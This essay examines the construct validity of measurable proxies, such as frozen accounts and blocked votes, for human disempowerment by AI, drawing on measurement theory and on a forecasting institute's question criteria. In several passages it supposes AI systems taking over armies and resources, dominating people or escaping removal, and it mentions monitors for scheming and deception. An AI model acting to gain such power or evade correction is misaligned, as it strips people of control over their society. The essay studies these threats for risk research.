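# The construct validity of measurable proxies for human disempowerment by AI

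## What construct validity is and why disempowerment needs proxies

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score or other indicator as a measure of a *construct*, a concept that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can see. Psychologists worked out the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety, and political scientists later applied it to concepts such as democracy. The disempowerment of humans by AI, in which people lose control over how their society develops, is also a construct. Anyone who wants to forecast it or notice it early therefore has to choose a *proxy*, a countable indicator that stands for it.

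Forecasters already use frozen bank accounts and blocked votes as proxies. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute report, includes both in a question about "administrative disempowerment", which resolves positively if AI systems in some country do such things on a large enough scale by 2030. The researchers were ultimately interested in AI-caused human extinction before 2100, and they asked experts to name earlier events that would change their estimates of it. Events suit this purpose because people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI can still agree on whether an event happened.

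Other monitors measure properties of AI systems rather than of the societies around them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a proposal with seven indicators, including scheming, deception and unauthorised resource acquisition, and notes that xAI measures deception and sycophancy in its models. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies users instead. Its researchers searched real conversations with AI assistants for "situational disempowerment", which depends partly on how inaccurate a person's beliefs about reality are. They say that in principle they want to measure every form of disempowerment, and that they chose this one because it is tractable, which is a reasonable way to start. But a deception rate, a share of misinformed users and a count of blocked votes could easily move in different directions, so anyone who treats one of them as a measure of disempowerment needs to justify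 that choice.

A bad proxy can do harm by missing disempowerment or by raising a false alarm. A *miss* is disempowerment without a proxy event. No accounts freeze, every citizen votes, and the monitor stays at zero, which reassures people while they lose control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink so subtly that nobody detects the change before humans have ceded authority. A *false alarm* is a proxy event without disempowerment. For example, a bad update to banks' fraud-detection software could lock a great many customers out of their accounts, but this software is routine automation that managers can switch off. If a monitor counts the lockout as humanity losing control, regulators may target useful software, and fewer people will listen to the next warning.

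### From an idea to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels, from a broad idea to a number. For fitness, the *background concept* is everything people mean by the word, including strength, stamina, a low resting pulse and looking well. The *systematized concept*, or defined concept, is the one meaning a researcher chooses, such as the ability to keep up hard aerobic effort. The *indicator* is a procedure for scoring people, such as measuring how far they can run in twelve minutes. The *score* is one person's result, such as 2,400 metres. *Operationalization* is the step from definition to indicator. The word also refers to the resulting written rule, which fixes what counts and at what threshold.

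People can object to how a test defines fitness or to how it measures it. A weightlifter who comes last in the run may say that stamina isn't fitness, which disputes the definition and can't be settled with a better stopwatch. A runner who had to run into a headwind is disputing the measurement. Adcock and Collier want to keep these objections separate, and they limit the question of validity to whether the scores capture the definition the researcher chose. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) similarly distinguishes the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct itself.

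Disempowerment can be described at the same levels. The background concept is "loss of human control", which could cover anything from a chatbot habit to an AI coup. One definition narrows this to the loss of *collective control*, people's joint ability to shape how their society develops through any institution or process. One indicator is the share of voting-age citizens whom AI systems prevent from taking part in a national election, and a score is the figure for one country in one year. Most of the difficulty arises in moving from the definition to the indicator, because the indicator covers only one of the many institutions and processes that the definition includes.

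Scores can also lead a researcher to revise the definition of a concept. Adcock and Collier describe how some elected governments in Central and South America could score as democratic even though the military kept "reserved domains" of power. Scholars therefore added to the definition a requirement that the elected government have a reasonable degree of power to rule. A count of blocked votes has the same weakness, because everyone may vote in an election whose winners decide very little.

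### What makes a measure valid

The simplest way to check a measure is to compare it with the thing itself, or with a criterion that everybody trusts. An employer, for example, can check whether scores on a test with wooden blocks match how well people later do the job. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with cases where no such criterion exists. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, their term for the system of laws that connects it with other constructs and with observations. To validate a measure, a researcher derives predictions from the network and tests whether the measure's results match them.

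Their example is an imaginary test, X, proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when an examiner tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation alone might mean that X measures academic ambition. But X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which a measure of ambition should correlate with. Taken together, these correlations count against the ambition interpretation and are consistent with X measuring anxiety.

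Two of their conditions matter a great deal for disempowerment. First, the network must connect to observation somewhere, through public steps of inference. A plausible story about why a measure should work is not enough because, as they put it, "Rationalization is not construct validation." Second, the people who use a measure must accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist means overt assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test works and the first that it doesn't. Similarly, someone who expects people to lose influence while keeping every legal right will justifiably reject a validation of blocked votes as a proxy if it assumes the opposite.

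Cronbach and Meehl also thought that validity comes in degrees, and they showed how to set upper and lower bounds on it. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent (.40²) of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36 per cent (.60²) is relevant. The relevant share would therefore be between 36 and 84 per cent.

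Only half of this calculation is possible for disempowerment. If counts of frozen accounts correlated .70 across countries with how far banks have automated, anyone who puts ordinary automation outside the construct could conclude that about half of the variation in those counts is irrelevant to disempowerment. The lower bound is harder to calculate, because it needs a second measure that everyone agrees responds to disempowerment, and nobody has one.

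Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, broadened validity into an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people put on scores and the actions they take because of them. Validity therefore belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test, so the same count of blocked votes may be a good measure of how badly electoral software works and a poor measure of disempowerment. Messick also counts measures of groups and institutions as scores, such as the school dropout rate, and includes the consequences of using a score in the judgement of validity. If alarms from a monitor led a government to ban harmless software, Messick would want to know whether the harm came from a fault in the measure or from an accurate measurement, which would make it a problem of policy.

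In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract. Correlations may help show whether a test is valid, but they don't make it valid. Borsboom and colleagues argued that validation research should study how the attribute produces the score.

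The two accounts have different implications for measuring something that may not have happened yet. Under the causal definition, a present-day count of frozen accounts can't be a valid measure of disempowerment as a completed state, because a state that doesn't exist can't cause accounts to be frozen. At best, the count predicts that state. The definition can apply if the attribute is instead collective control, which people now have to some degree and could have less of. Researchers would then need to trace how a drop in control would lead to a blocked vote.

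Cronbach and Meehl's account is more permissive. It allows a new construct to start with a thin network, though its meaning stays loose until research fills the network in. They compared the process to lifting oneself by one's bootstraps. Touch was once the criterion for how hot a thing was, and people trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved so much more consistent that they replaced touch as the criterion. But this depended on observers being able to watch objects heat and cool repeatedly and compare results. Nobody has observed repeated cases of civilisations losing control to AI, so a thin network for disempowerment could stay thin for a long time. It is probably safer for someone building a proxy to define the construct as a quantity that already varies, since both accounts can then be applied to it.

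### How a measure goes wrong

Messick named two faults and thought every assessment has some of both. *Underrepresentation* means leaving out part of the construct, as a driving test does if nobody has to park. A count of blocked votes leaves out whatever happens in companies, courts and armies. *Irrelevant variance* means that the score also depends on things outside the construct. Weak readers who know their history lose marks on a history exam written in difficult prose, and a count of frozen accounts goes up when a bank's fraud filter malfunctions. Underrepresentation tends to produce misses and irrelevant variance tends to produce false alarms, although irrelevant variance can also lower a count, for instance where a government hides its records.

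*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one continuum. *Reliability* is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, while validity is shown by agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. If two clerks apply the same rule to the same electoral records and get the same count, the count is reliable. If interviews with people who tried to vote point to the same countries as the records do, that is *convergent* evidence of validity. *Discriminant* evidence is low agreement with measures of something else. A measure of disempowerment by AI that ranks countries the same way as a measure of ordinary state repression is probably measuring repression.

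Real measures often do badly on these tests. Campbell and Fiske reexamined 1934 data on schoolchildren, in which peer ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only .13 with courtesy on a word-association test. The results depended far more on the method than on the trait. They also discussed a social intelligence test whose parts correlated between .23 and .31 with one another, and about as strongly or more so with the parts of a mental alertness test. Similarly, counts of frozen accounts, blocked votes and lost housing might correlate across countries merely because some governments publish their records and others don't.

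### Whether a blocked vote is a symptom or a part

Psychometricians distinguish two kinds of indicators and test them differently. *Reflective* indicators are effects of a construct, as a fever is an effect of an infection. They should correlate because they share a cause, and a doctor who can't take a temperature can still rely on other symptoms. *Formative* indicators are parts of a construct, as income, schooling and occupation together make up socioeconomic status. They needn't correlate, since plenty of people have long schooling and low incomes, but dropping one changes what the construct is.

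A blocked vote can reasonably be read as either a symptom of disempowerment or a part of it. If AI systems have come to run a state and nobody can overrule them, blocked votes are symptoms of a loss that happened earlier and elsewhere, and frozen accounts should tend to appear in the same countries. If people still run everything else, but an automated registry wrongly strikes off a tenth of the electorate with no appeal before the polls close, the blocked votes are part of the disempowerment. Those citizens have lost some of their share in collective control, without any hidden condition behind the loss. Blocked votes could also cause further loss if officials who no longer answer to those voters go on to hand more decisions to machines.

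If collective control is an ability that people exercise through institutions, the second reading fits better, because voting is one of those institutions. This reading also demands more of a researcher, who can't rely on correlations between events and has to argue that the list covers the main ways people steer a society and justify the weight given to each. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, a part doesn't measure the whole, because the whole doesn't cause it. A researcher who mixes symptoms and parts in one list needs both kinds of argument.

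### Validity in the evaluation of AI

AI researchers came to these ideas late, mostly through worries about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought measurement theory into computer science in 2021, in work on algorithmic fairness. *Position* (2025) applied the approach to generative AI. It offers seven ways to question a measure, from face validity (does it look reasonable to a colleague?) to consequential validity (what follows from using it?). Later that year, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of these used a contested definition of what they tested, or no definition, and that a little under half had neither an argument nor evidence for their validity.

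Three papers from 2026 propose different remedies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* recommends the formal models of psychological measurement, because a reliable benchmark is only a means of estimating a model's capabilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* returns to Cronbach and Meehl, because their account lets researchers study "reasoning" in a model without first deciding whether reasoning exists there. Borsboom and colleagues would require that decision first. *Measurement Without Validity* includes a simpler check, whether an evaluation covers the full construct or only a subset that is easy to measure. Researchers can apply these methods to many models and repeat the tests whenever they like, but anyone monitoring disempowerment has at most a couple of hundred countries to compare, and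 perhaps none where disempowerment has occurred.

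## Defining the loss of collective human control

Whether blocked votes are a good proxy for disempowerment depends on what disempowerment means. It could mean the loss of collective control, but philosophers and AI researchers have also proposed other kinds of loss.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes three senses of disempowerment, each based on a different notion of power. *Power-over* is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has this power over players, but they have consented to it and the coach uses it to help them, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. *Domination* is being subject to power-over that is illegitimate. Bales leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it plausibly matters whether the holder could use it against people's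 interests. Domination can be only potential, since the holder may never use the power. Bales thinks potential domination would follow fairly clearly if highly capable AI systems controlled armies and economies, so he concentrates on *active* domination, in which the systems use their power.

*Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and Bales is mainly interested in the capacity to build a good life. *Incapacitation* is the loss of that capacity, for example when people can no longer get food and shelter or form friendships.

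Bales uses *disenfranchisement* to mean humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which is much broader than the ordinary sense of losing the vote. Rule by a single human dictator doesn't count, because a human still decides where civilisation goes. Cases where AI systems steer civilisation by shaping what people want don't count either, although Bales thinks they raise similar issues.

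Bales argues that AI systems could gain power without humans losing it, and that assuming otherwise confuses power-over (control over others) with power-to (the ability to achieve one's goals). Power-over always comes at someone's expense, but a researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, through wealth and options, while patients gain health. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to, since money and technology help with almost any goal. Humans lose out only if something else happens, such as the systems using their power to control people or taking resources that people need.

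The other conditions for disempowerment depend on how severe the outcome is. AI systems with modest goals would need few resources and have little reason to run civilisation. Bales thinks large-scale incapacitation or disenfranchisement becomes plausible mainly if some systems have *broadly scoped* goals, which cover long periods and vast scales. To disempower people by controlling them, the systems would also have to be in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to gain from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Force would also have to serve them better than trade. These two conditions don't apply if the systems take resources instead, but to incapacitate humanity that way they would have to be able to seize nearly everything. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment need extremely strong AI empowerment, and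 that the case for expecting such empowerment is speculative.

Milder losses of control require far less of an AI system than radical disempowerment does. A bank's software, for example, can incapacitate customers for a week without having any goals. Such events could be common even if AI never came close to the power that radical disempowerment requires, so without further argument, a forecaster can learn little about radical disempowerment by counting them.

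### Control as setting and achieving goals

Most definitions of "loss of control", including official ones, are about humans failing to constrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* instead defines control as people's ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, someone who wins a fair lottery didn't control the result, because they couldn't win reliably, and nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway.

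Control in this sense has four requirements, illustrated here by humanity's response to the thinning ozone layer. First, people must be able to set and change goals. Second, they need a working *control loop*, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. People detected the thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals that caused it and put the bans into effect. Third, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls *requisite variety*. The bans would have failed if governments had been unable to enforce them. Fourth, the goals of the parts must be compatible with the goal of the whole. Chemical firms' goals would have conflicted with humanity's if the firms had kept selling the banned chemicals in secret.

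AI can damage any of these without gaining control of anything. For example, litigants lose control over their cases if fake evidence made with AI overwhelms the courts. Several groups can also lose control at once. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the market for business access to language models through APIs, so a fault at one of them could disrupt many firms at the same time.

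The definition is broad enough to include a person missing a train or a government losing an election. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* therefore requires specifying who has control and at what level. A delivery company doesn't control how its drivers steer, but it can still control whether the parcels arrive. A loss at a low level may do little harm if people can recover from it and still pursue their larger goals.

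The breadth of this definition helps with measurement, because control in this sense already varies. But the definition is much harder to apply to humanity as a whole, which has no central authority or explicit objectives. Humanity's goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people, and an observer may have to infer them from behaviour. An observer with no other evidence can always conclude that people wanted whatever they got, and will then never find a loss of control. A usable measure would need separate evidence of what people wanted, such as surveys or the programmes on which they elected their governments.

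### Agency as a scale, with permanence as a separate condition

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) represents effective human agency at a given time as a number, *H*, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). To score highly, people need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, but they don't need to supervise every machine.

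Sienicki and Sienicki's number is conceptual shorthand, with no calibration or threshold. They also don't specify how influence is distributed or which decisions people must be able to contest. A value of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has half as much say as before, or one where half the population has none.

A low value isn't enough for permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki say that dependence, temporary delegation and a finite interruption of control don't meet this condition. They use a second quantity for the risk of permanence. If *F* is some hazardous process involving AI and *E* is the permanent loss of meaningful agency, then

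*Q* = P(not *E* | *F*)

is the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given that the process happens.

One country can score lower than another on *H* but higher on *Q*. Suppose the first country has automated its ministries badly, so *H* is only 0.2, but has kept its trained officials and paper records, so *Q* is 0.9. In the second country *H* is 0.7, but the government is dismissing everyone who could run the state without AI, and *Q* is 0.3. People in the first country have less influence today, but people in the second are in more danger of losing theirs permanently. A count of this year's blocked votes could at best reflect *H*. Even a very low *Q* wouldn't prove that a permanent loss had occurred. To prove that, a researcher would have to explain why people could no longer restore their influence.

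### Five questions for any definition

These accounts disagree about whose control is lost, over what, to whom, to what degree, and for how long.

Definitions differ in whose control they cover. Incapacitation can happen to one person, whereas disenfranchisement can happen only to humanity as a whole. The goal-based account applies to individuals, groups and the whole species, and a group can lose control while its members or rivals keep theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki use a single figure for humanity.

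Accounts of control differ in what they take it to be over. Bales distinguishes control over people's actions, their daily lives and the direction of civilisation. On the goal-based account, control is always over particular goals, so someone can control one goal without controlling another. Situational disempowerment, as defined in *Who's in Charge?*, covers false beliefs as well as judgements and actions that don't fit a person's own values. People could avoid all of these and still live in a society whose direction no human controls.

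Definitions differ on whether anyone must gain the control that humanity loses. In Bales's disenfranchisement, AI systems take over humanity's role. The goal-based account does not require anyone to gain anything. Neither does permanent loss of agency, which requires only that humanity's influence is gone, though Sienicki and Sienicki describe a transfer of authority to AI as one way it could happen.

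Each account treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and none provides a threshold. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold and defend it.

Definitions treat the duration of a loss of control differently. Bales sets no minimum. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* includes temporary losses but gives most weight to whether people can recover from them. Sienicki and Sienicki consider only a permanent loss existential.

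Defining the construct as collective control answers the first two questions, because people hold this control together and it concerns how their society develops. The other three questions remain open, so two researchers could both say they were measuring the loss of collective control while using incompatible rules.

### Why collective control isn't a sum of freedoms

Adding up how free each person is may overstate a group's collective control, as a case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrates. Ten people are in a locked room, and each can reach a key that would let one person out, after which the door would never open again. Because nobody has left, each of them is still free to go, so the sum of their freedoms seems about as high as it would be if they could all walk out in turn. But they are not free as a group, because only one of them can ever leave.

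*Does collective unfreedom matter?* defends summing individual freedom by counting domination as a loss of freedom. On Philip Pettit's republican theory, people are less free to the extent that others hold uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if those others never use it. Any prisoner could trap the other nine by leaving, so the prisoners dominate one another, and counting this domination lowers the sum. The article also raises a difficulty with abandoning the sum. A person belongs to a social class, perhaps a church, and the set of everyone with the same surname, and it isn't obvious which of these groups should have a freedom of its own.

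This may well solve the puzzle about freedom, but people can lose control without anyone dominating them. Suppose thousands of people fish in a lake, each from a small boat. No boat takes enough fish to affect anyone else's catch, so nobody has power over anybody else, and they can all fish as they please. Together they empty the lake, although they all wanted the fish to last. A council that set binding quotas would take an option away from each person but give them collective control over the lake. Choosing the relevant group is also less difficult here, because the decision determines the group, such as the people who depend on the lake or those who live under a country's laws.

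Loss of control to AI could work in the same way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes gradual disempowerment, in which humanity could slowly lose control through many local acts of delegation that are often rational in themselves.

Some researchers combine individual measures into a collective one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a figure for aggregate human power to guide a robot's behaviour. Adding a person with unlimited power leaves the figure unchanged, and transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it. These are sensible rules for a machine that shouldn't side with the powerful, although *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which proposes a similar objective, notes that a system pursuing it might redistribute power between people. Such a total is a weak measure of collective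 control because it could rise as each person becomes able to do more alone, even while people decide less and less together.

### Willing delegation

Researchers disagree about whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, classes the delegation of key decisions to AI under "loss of human agency and autonomy". It lists possible results that include people feeling disempowered and becoming less able to think for themselves. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* holds that neither deference nor losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS, is disempowering in itself. Under its definition, deference disempowers people only if it distorts their beliefs or leads to judgements and actions that don't fit their values.

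Whether people agreed to the delegation doesn't settle whether they have lost control. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. It also found that some users regretted sending messages written by AI, including one who said "it wasn't me".

People can also keep the right to decide after they have stopped making the decisions themselves. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisations, draws on economists' distinction between formal authority, which is the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. An AI system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still approve every decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes how habit can produce the same result,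 because overseers who receive too many approval requests may begin to approve them without much thought.

Pettit's theory suggests a better test than consent. People control someone else's power if they can prevent its use, stop it once it has begun or impose consequences afterwards, whether directly or through others. A householder can close the door to a visiting friend, ask her to leave or call the police. People who delegate to AI keep control if they can in practice refuse the system's advice, halt the system, and replace it or penalise its operator, all without excessive hardship. A formal right to do these things isn't enough if nobody remembers how to do the work the system took over.

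By this test, an irrevocable transfer of government to AI would be a loss of control even if every citizen had voted for it. The citizens were in control when they voted, since they set a goal and achieved it, but the goal-based account also requires the ability to change goals, which they gave up. Whether they chose well is a separate question. Bales also leaves open whether some disempowerment might be desirable, and a measure should do the same. Otherwise, people who disagree about the value of AI government would also disagree about whether it has arrived.

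### Four cases

Four imaginary cases show how far apart the definitions are.

- **The freeze.** A bank's AI system freezes two million accounts on a Monday. On Friday a court orders the bank to release them, and it complies.
- **The silent takeover.** AI systems control armies, research and most resources, and nobody can remove them. People keep their homes, jobs and friends, and daily life continues.
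- **The parliament.** Citizens freely elect a parliament whose members can reject any bill, but every bill they pass is the work of an AI system.
- **The junta.** Ten officers seize a country and hold it with AI surveillance and armed drones, which do what the officers tell them.

| Case | Domination by AI | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement | Goal-based account | Permanent loss of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
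| Freeze | Brief at most | Yes, for days | No | Customers lose control; society keeps it | No |
| Silent takeover | Potential only | No | Yes | People control daily life but not society's direction | Yes, if nobody can ever reverse it |
| Parliament | Doubtful | No | Depends on members' real influence | Depends on whether voters can turn new goals into law | No, while members can take the work back |
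| Junta | No; the officers dominate | Probably, for many | No | Officers gain control; others lose it | Unclear without a rule on distribution |

In the freeze, two million customers lose almost all control over their own money to a bank and its software for four days. This description answers all five questions, and the answers count against treating the case as a loss of collective control, because the public keeps its influence over how society develops. A court also stops the interference while it is going on, so a human institution still has control over the bank's power. The case is serious as incapacitation, since some customers can't buy food or pay rent. A count of frozen accounts would be a reasonable measure of that harm, but it would falsely indicate a loss of collective control.

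A count of frozen accounts and blocked votes would miss the silent takeover. The count stays at zero while humanity loses almost all control over the direction of society to AI systems, for as long as nobody can remove them. Bales discusses a much larger version, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. He classes this as disenfranchisement but accepts that some would deny it is disempowerment, because humanity could still flourish in its own corner. The goal-based account is hard to apply if people have stopped wanting to steer society, because they may achieve every goal they still have. A researcher would have to find out what happens when people want something that the systems oppose, and such a conflict might never arise.

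The parliament is hard to classify because the description leaves out facts that matter. Officials already draft laws for many parliaments on ministers' instructions, and few people regard this as a loss of control. If members tell the AI system what they want, amend its drafts and sometimes reject them, they have delegated a skilled task. If the system also decides which problems deserve a bill and members pass whatever it drafts, they have lost most of their real authority, though they keep their formal authority. How long that loss lasts depends on whether anyone can still write a law without the system. Voters may have lost more control than members, for instance if election results do not change what the system proposes. The official record could show full turnout and properly passed laws in all of these cases.

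Under the junta, ten officers take control of the government and much of daily life from the population for as long as they stay in power. Bales recognises that humans could use AI to disempower other humans, but he sets this aside to concentrate on takeover. Disenfranchisement doesn't apply while humans still make the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki's scale gives no clear result because it has no rule for weighing ten powerful officers against millions of powerless subjects. The aggregate in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* has such a rule, under which the officers' gains would do little to offset everyone else's losses.

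Suppose a junta uses AI to hold a country. If collective control belongs to the country's people together, they have lost it, but it is harder to say whether they have lost it to AI. A researcher who counts only losses to AI systems will exclude this case, even though the officers might have been unable to hold the country without AI. A researcher who counts every loss that AI makes easier will include it, but will then have to separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary dictatorship, since dictators have long frozen accounts and blocked votes without AI.

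## Turning the concept into events that can be counted

To decide which frozen accounts count as lost control, a forecaster needs a rule as well as a definition. For the administrative disempowerment question, an expert first described a kind of event in an interview, and a team at the Forecasting Research Institute then rewrote the description as criteria that a stranger could check years later. McCaslin and colleagues print the two texts together, so readers can compare them.

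### From an interview to a question

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer explained what a conditional tree is (a diagram that links near-future events to a distant one by probabilities) and asked how likely the expert thought it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The expert then brainstormed events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening by an early date such as 2030 and would raise this estimate a lot. The expert chose the best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new estimate assuming that this had happened. They then repeated the exercise for later dates.

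One expert, whose identity the institute kept confidential, suggested a "warning shot", meaning a harmful event that alerts people to a greater danger. In the expert's prompt (the institute's term for a raw suggestion), AI leaves lots of people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important administrative domain, for instance by putting them on a blacklist. The lockout causes significant harm, and the response is insufficient, such as a "crappy workaround" or "security theater", which means measures that look protective but protect nobody.

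Eight question writers at the institute turned the prompts into questions. For each prompt, one of them drafted several versions from the interview notes, the rest of the team commented, and the interviewer had the final say. They compared the versions on how much of the original idea each captured, how easy it would be to resolve, and how much mental effort it would demand of forecasters. They also considered false alarms and misses by imagining cases in which a version would give a wrong yes or a wrong no.

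The writers mainly wanted to keep as much of the expert's intention as possible in a question that people could resolve, and to make the answer informative. To make it informative, they moved thresholds or removed elements that made a yes or a no too close to certain. McCaslin and colleagues say that they sometimes made events more probable at this stage, usually by dropping conditions, which also simplified the questions.

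The second aim makes sense for forecasting, because an answer that everyone can foresee changes few minds. But it can make a question a worse measure of its construct. Suppose fraud software improves so much that freezes affecting 1 per cent of customers become routine. A writer who wants an uncertain answer would raise the threshold to perhaps 3 per cent, although each frozen customer is just as locked out as before. The threshold would then depend partly on what forecasters expect, when it should depend on how much control people have lost.

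### The five criteria

The question resolves positively if at least one of the five criteria is met by 2030. The table has six rows because there are two ways to meet the criterion on assets.

| Domain | What AI systems do | Minimum scale in one country | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets, by people | Keep people from all or a "non-trivial fraction" of their financial assets | 1% of the population | One year |
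| Assets, by value | Keep domestic entities from their assets | Assets worth 0.5% of GDP | One year |
| Voting | Stop citizens of voting age from casting votes in a national election, or throw their votes out | 5% of citizens of voting age | None |
| Movement | Restrict movement through flight or other travel bans, or by revoking documents such as passports and driving licences | More than 3% of residents | Three months |
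| Internet access | Restrict access to the internet generally, or to lawful "parts or functions" of it | More than 10% of the population | Three months |
| Housing or employment | Legally restrict access to housing or employment of a certain type or in a certain area | More than 5% of citizens | One year |

The voting criterion applies only in liberal democracies. For the two rows on assets, the AI systems must operate domestically, meaning that an entity in the country deployed or contracted them.

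### Comparing the prompt with the criteria

"Lots of people" was defined as a share of one country's population, which gives judges something to check but has odd results. Travel bans on 12,100 people in a country of 400,000 would be enough for a yes, but bans on 2.9 per cent of the residents of every country, well over 200 million people in total, would not.

None of the criteria requires anything as severe as losing control of one's own destiny. If an AI system bars someone from flying for three months, that person can still vote, change jobs and take the train. The rows with a one-year minimum come closer, because a year without savings or without the right to work in one's profession can change the course of a person's life.

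The expert left the administrative domain open, and the writers named five. Their choice is sensible, but it leaves out medical care, welfare benefits, immigration decisions and the courts. If a health service's AI system wrongly refused treatment to a fifth of the population for two years, it would not count under any of the criteria. The criteria therefore underrepresent even the expert's own idea, which is already much narrower than collective control.

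To capture "by AI", most of the criteria require that AI systems be "responsible for" the restriction, and a judge needs a separate rule for deciding when they are. The criteria include no separate test for significant harm. Scale and duration are apparently meant to stand in for it, which works badly when a restriction is long but trivial, such as a three-month travel ban on somebody who had no plans to travel.

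The largest change is that the question leaves out the insufficient response. The same team did write a test for this in another question, on AI-related deaths. That question has the code CX50, so it probably came from the same expert as CX30. For the answer to be yes, AI systems must cause more than a million deaths that no human in nominal control intended. Within two years, a panel of experts must also judge that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10 per cent. A third question, about companies whose use of AI does repeated damage, has a simpler test that needs no panel. It requires a second disaster of the same general type within five years of the first.

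McCaslin and colleagues don't explain why the administrative question has neither test. Time may be part of the reason, because nobody could complete a two-year test of a 2029 event by 2030. Adding a condition would also have made a "yes" answer less likely.

The omission matters because an event can raise or lower the risk of extinction depending on how people respond to it. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the study online, a reader asked why experts thought a warning shot would raise the risk, since it might frighten governments into acting. One of the researchers replied that experts might not expect this type of warning shot to prompt a helpful reaction, or might think it particularly hard to recover from. The researcher added that in a separate project, a similar group of worried participants would have lowered their estimates after warning shots that killed large numbers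 of people or did great damage. Forecasters who answer the administrative question have to imagine the response, so two who agree about the event may imagine opposite responses.

The criteria also don't cover whether people can appeal. In two hypothetical countries, AI systems ban 4 per cent of residents from travelling for four months. In the first, a human official hears every appeal and lifts every mistaken ban, but has a four-month backlog. In the second, no official can lift a ban. Both countries meet the criteria, although by Pettit's test only people in the first have kept some control over the system.

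A minimum duration can partly replace an appeal test, because it excludes events that are soon reversed. The imaginary bank that froze two million accounts on a Monday and released them on Friday under a court order wouldn't count, because the freeze has to last a year. But the voting criterion has no minimum duration, so the answer would remain yes even if a court annulled the election and ordered a new one within a month.

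A question closer to the prompt could require that most people who appealed went three months without a decision from a human with the power to lift the restriction. It could also adopt the requirement of a second, similar event. Both additions would make the question slower to resolve and require records that some governments don't keep.

### Mostly incapacitation

In Bales's terms, most of the criteria describe the incapacitation of individuals. People who can't access their savings may be unable to buy food, people barred from certain housing have fewer places to live, and restrictions on travel or the internet can separate people from friends and family. The criteria don't specify some details that affect how incapacitated people are, such as whether they have lost access to the whole internet or to one website.

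The second row on assets doesn't clearly fit any of the three senses. If one very large company lost access to assets worth 0.5 per cent of GDP, the answer would be yes, even if the company kept paying its staff from other funds and no individual noticed a difference.

Any of the restrictions could also involve domination, because someone or something is controlling what people can do. But domination requires illegitimate power, and none of the criteria distinguishes an arbitrary blacklist from a travel ban that a court imposed under a law most citizens support. Anyone classifying an event would also need to know whether the power belonged to the AI system or to the officials who used it.

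No criterion describes disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, which is humanity's loss of influence over civilisation. The voting criterion comes closest, since elections are one way people steer a society together. But if 5 per cent of citizens lose the vote, the other 95 per cent may still vote and humans still win the seats. A separate test would have to establish whether the missing votes changed who makes decisions.

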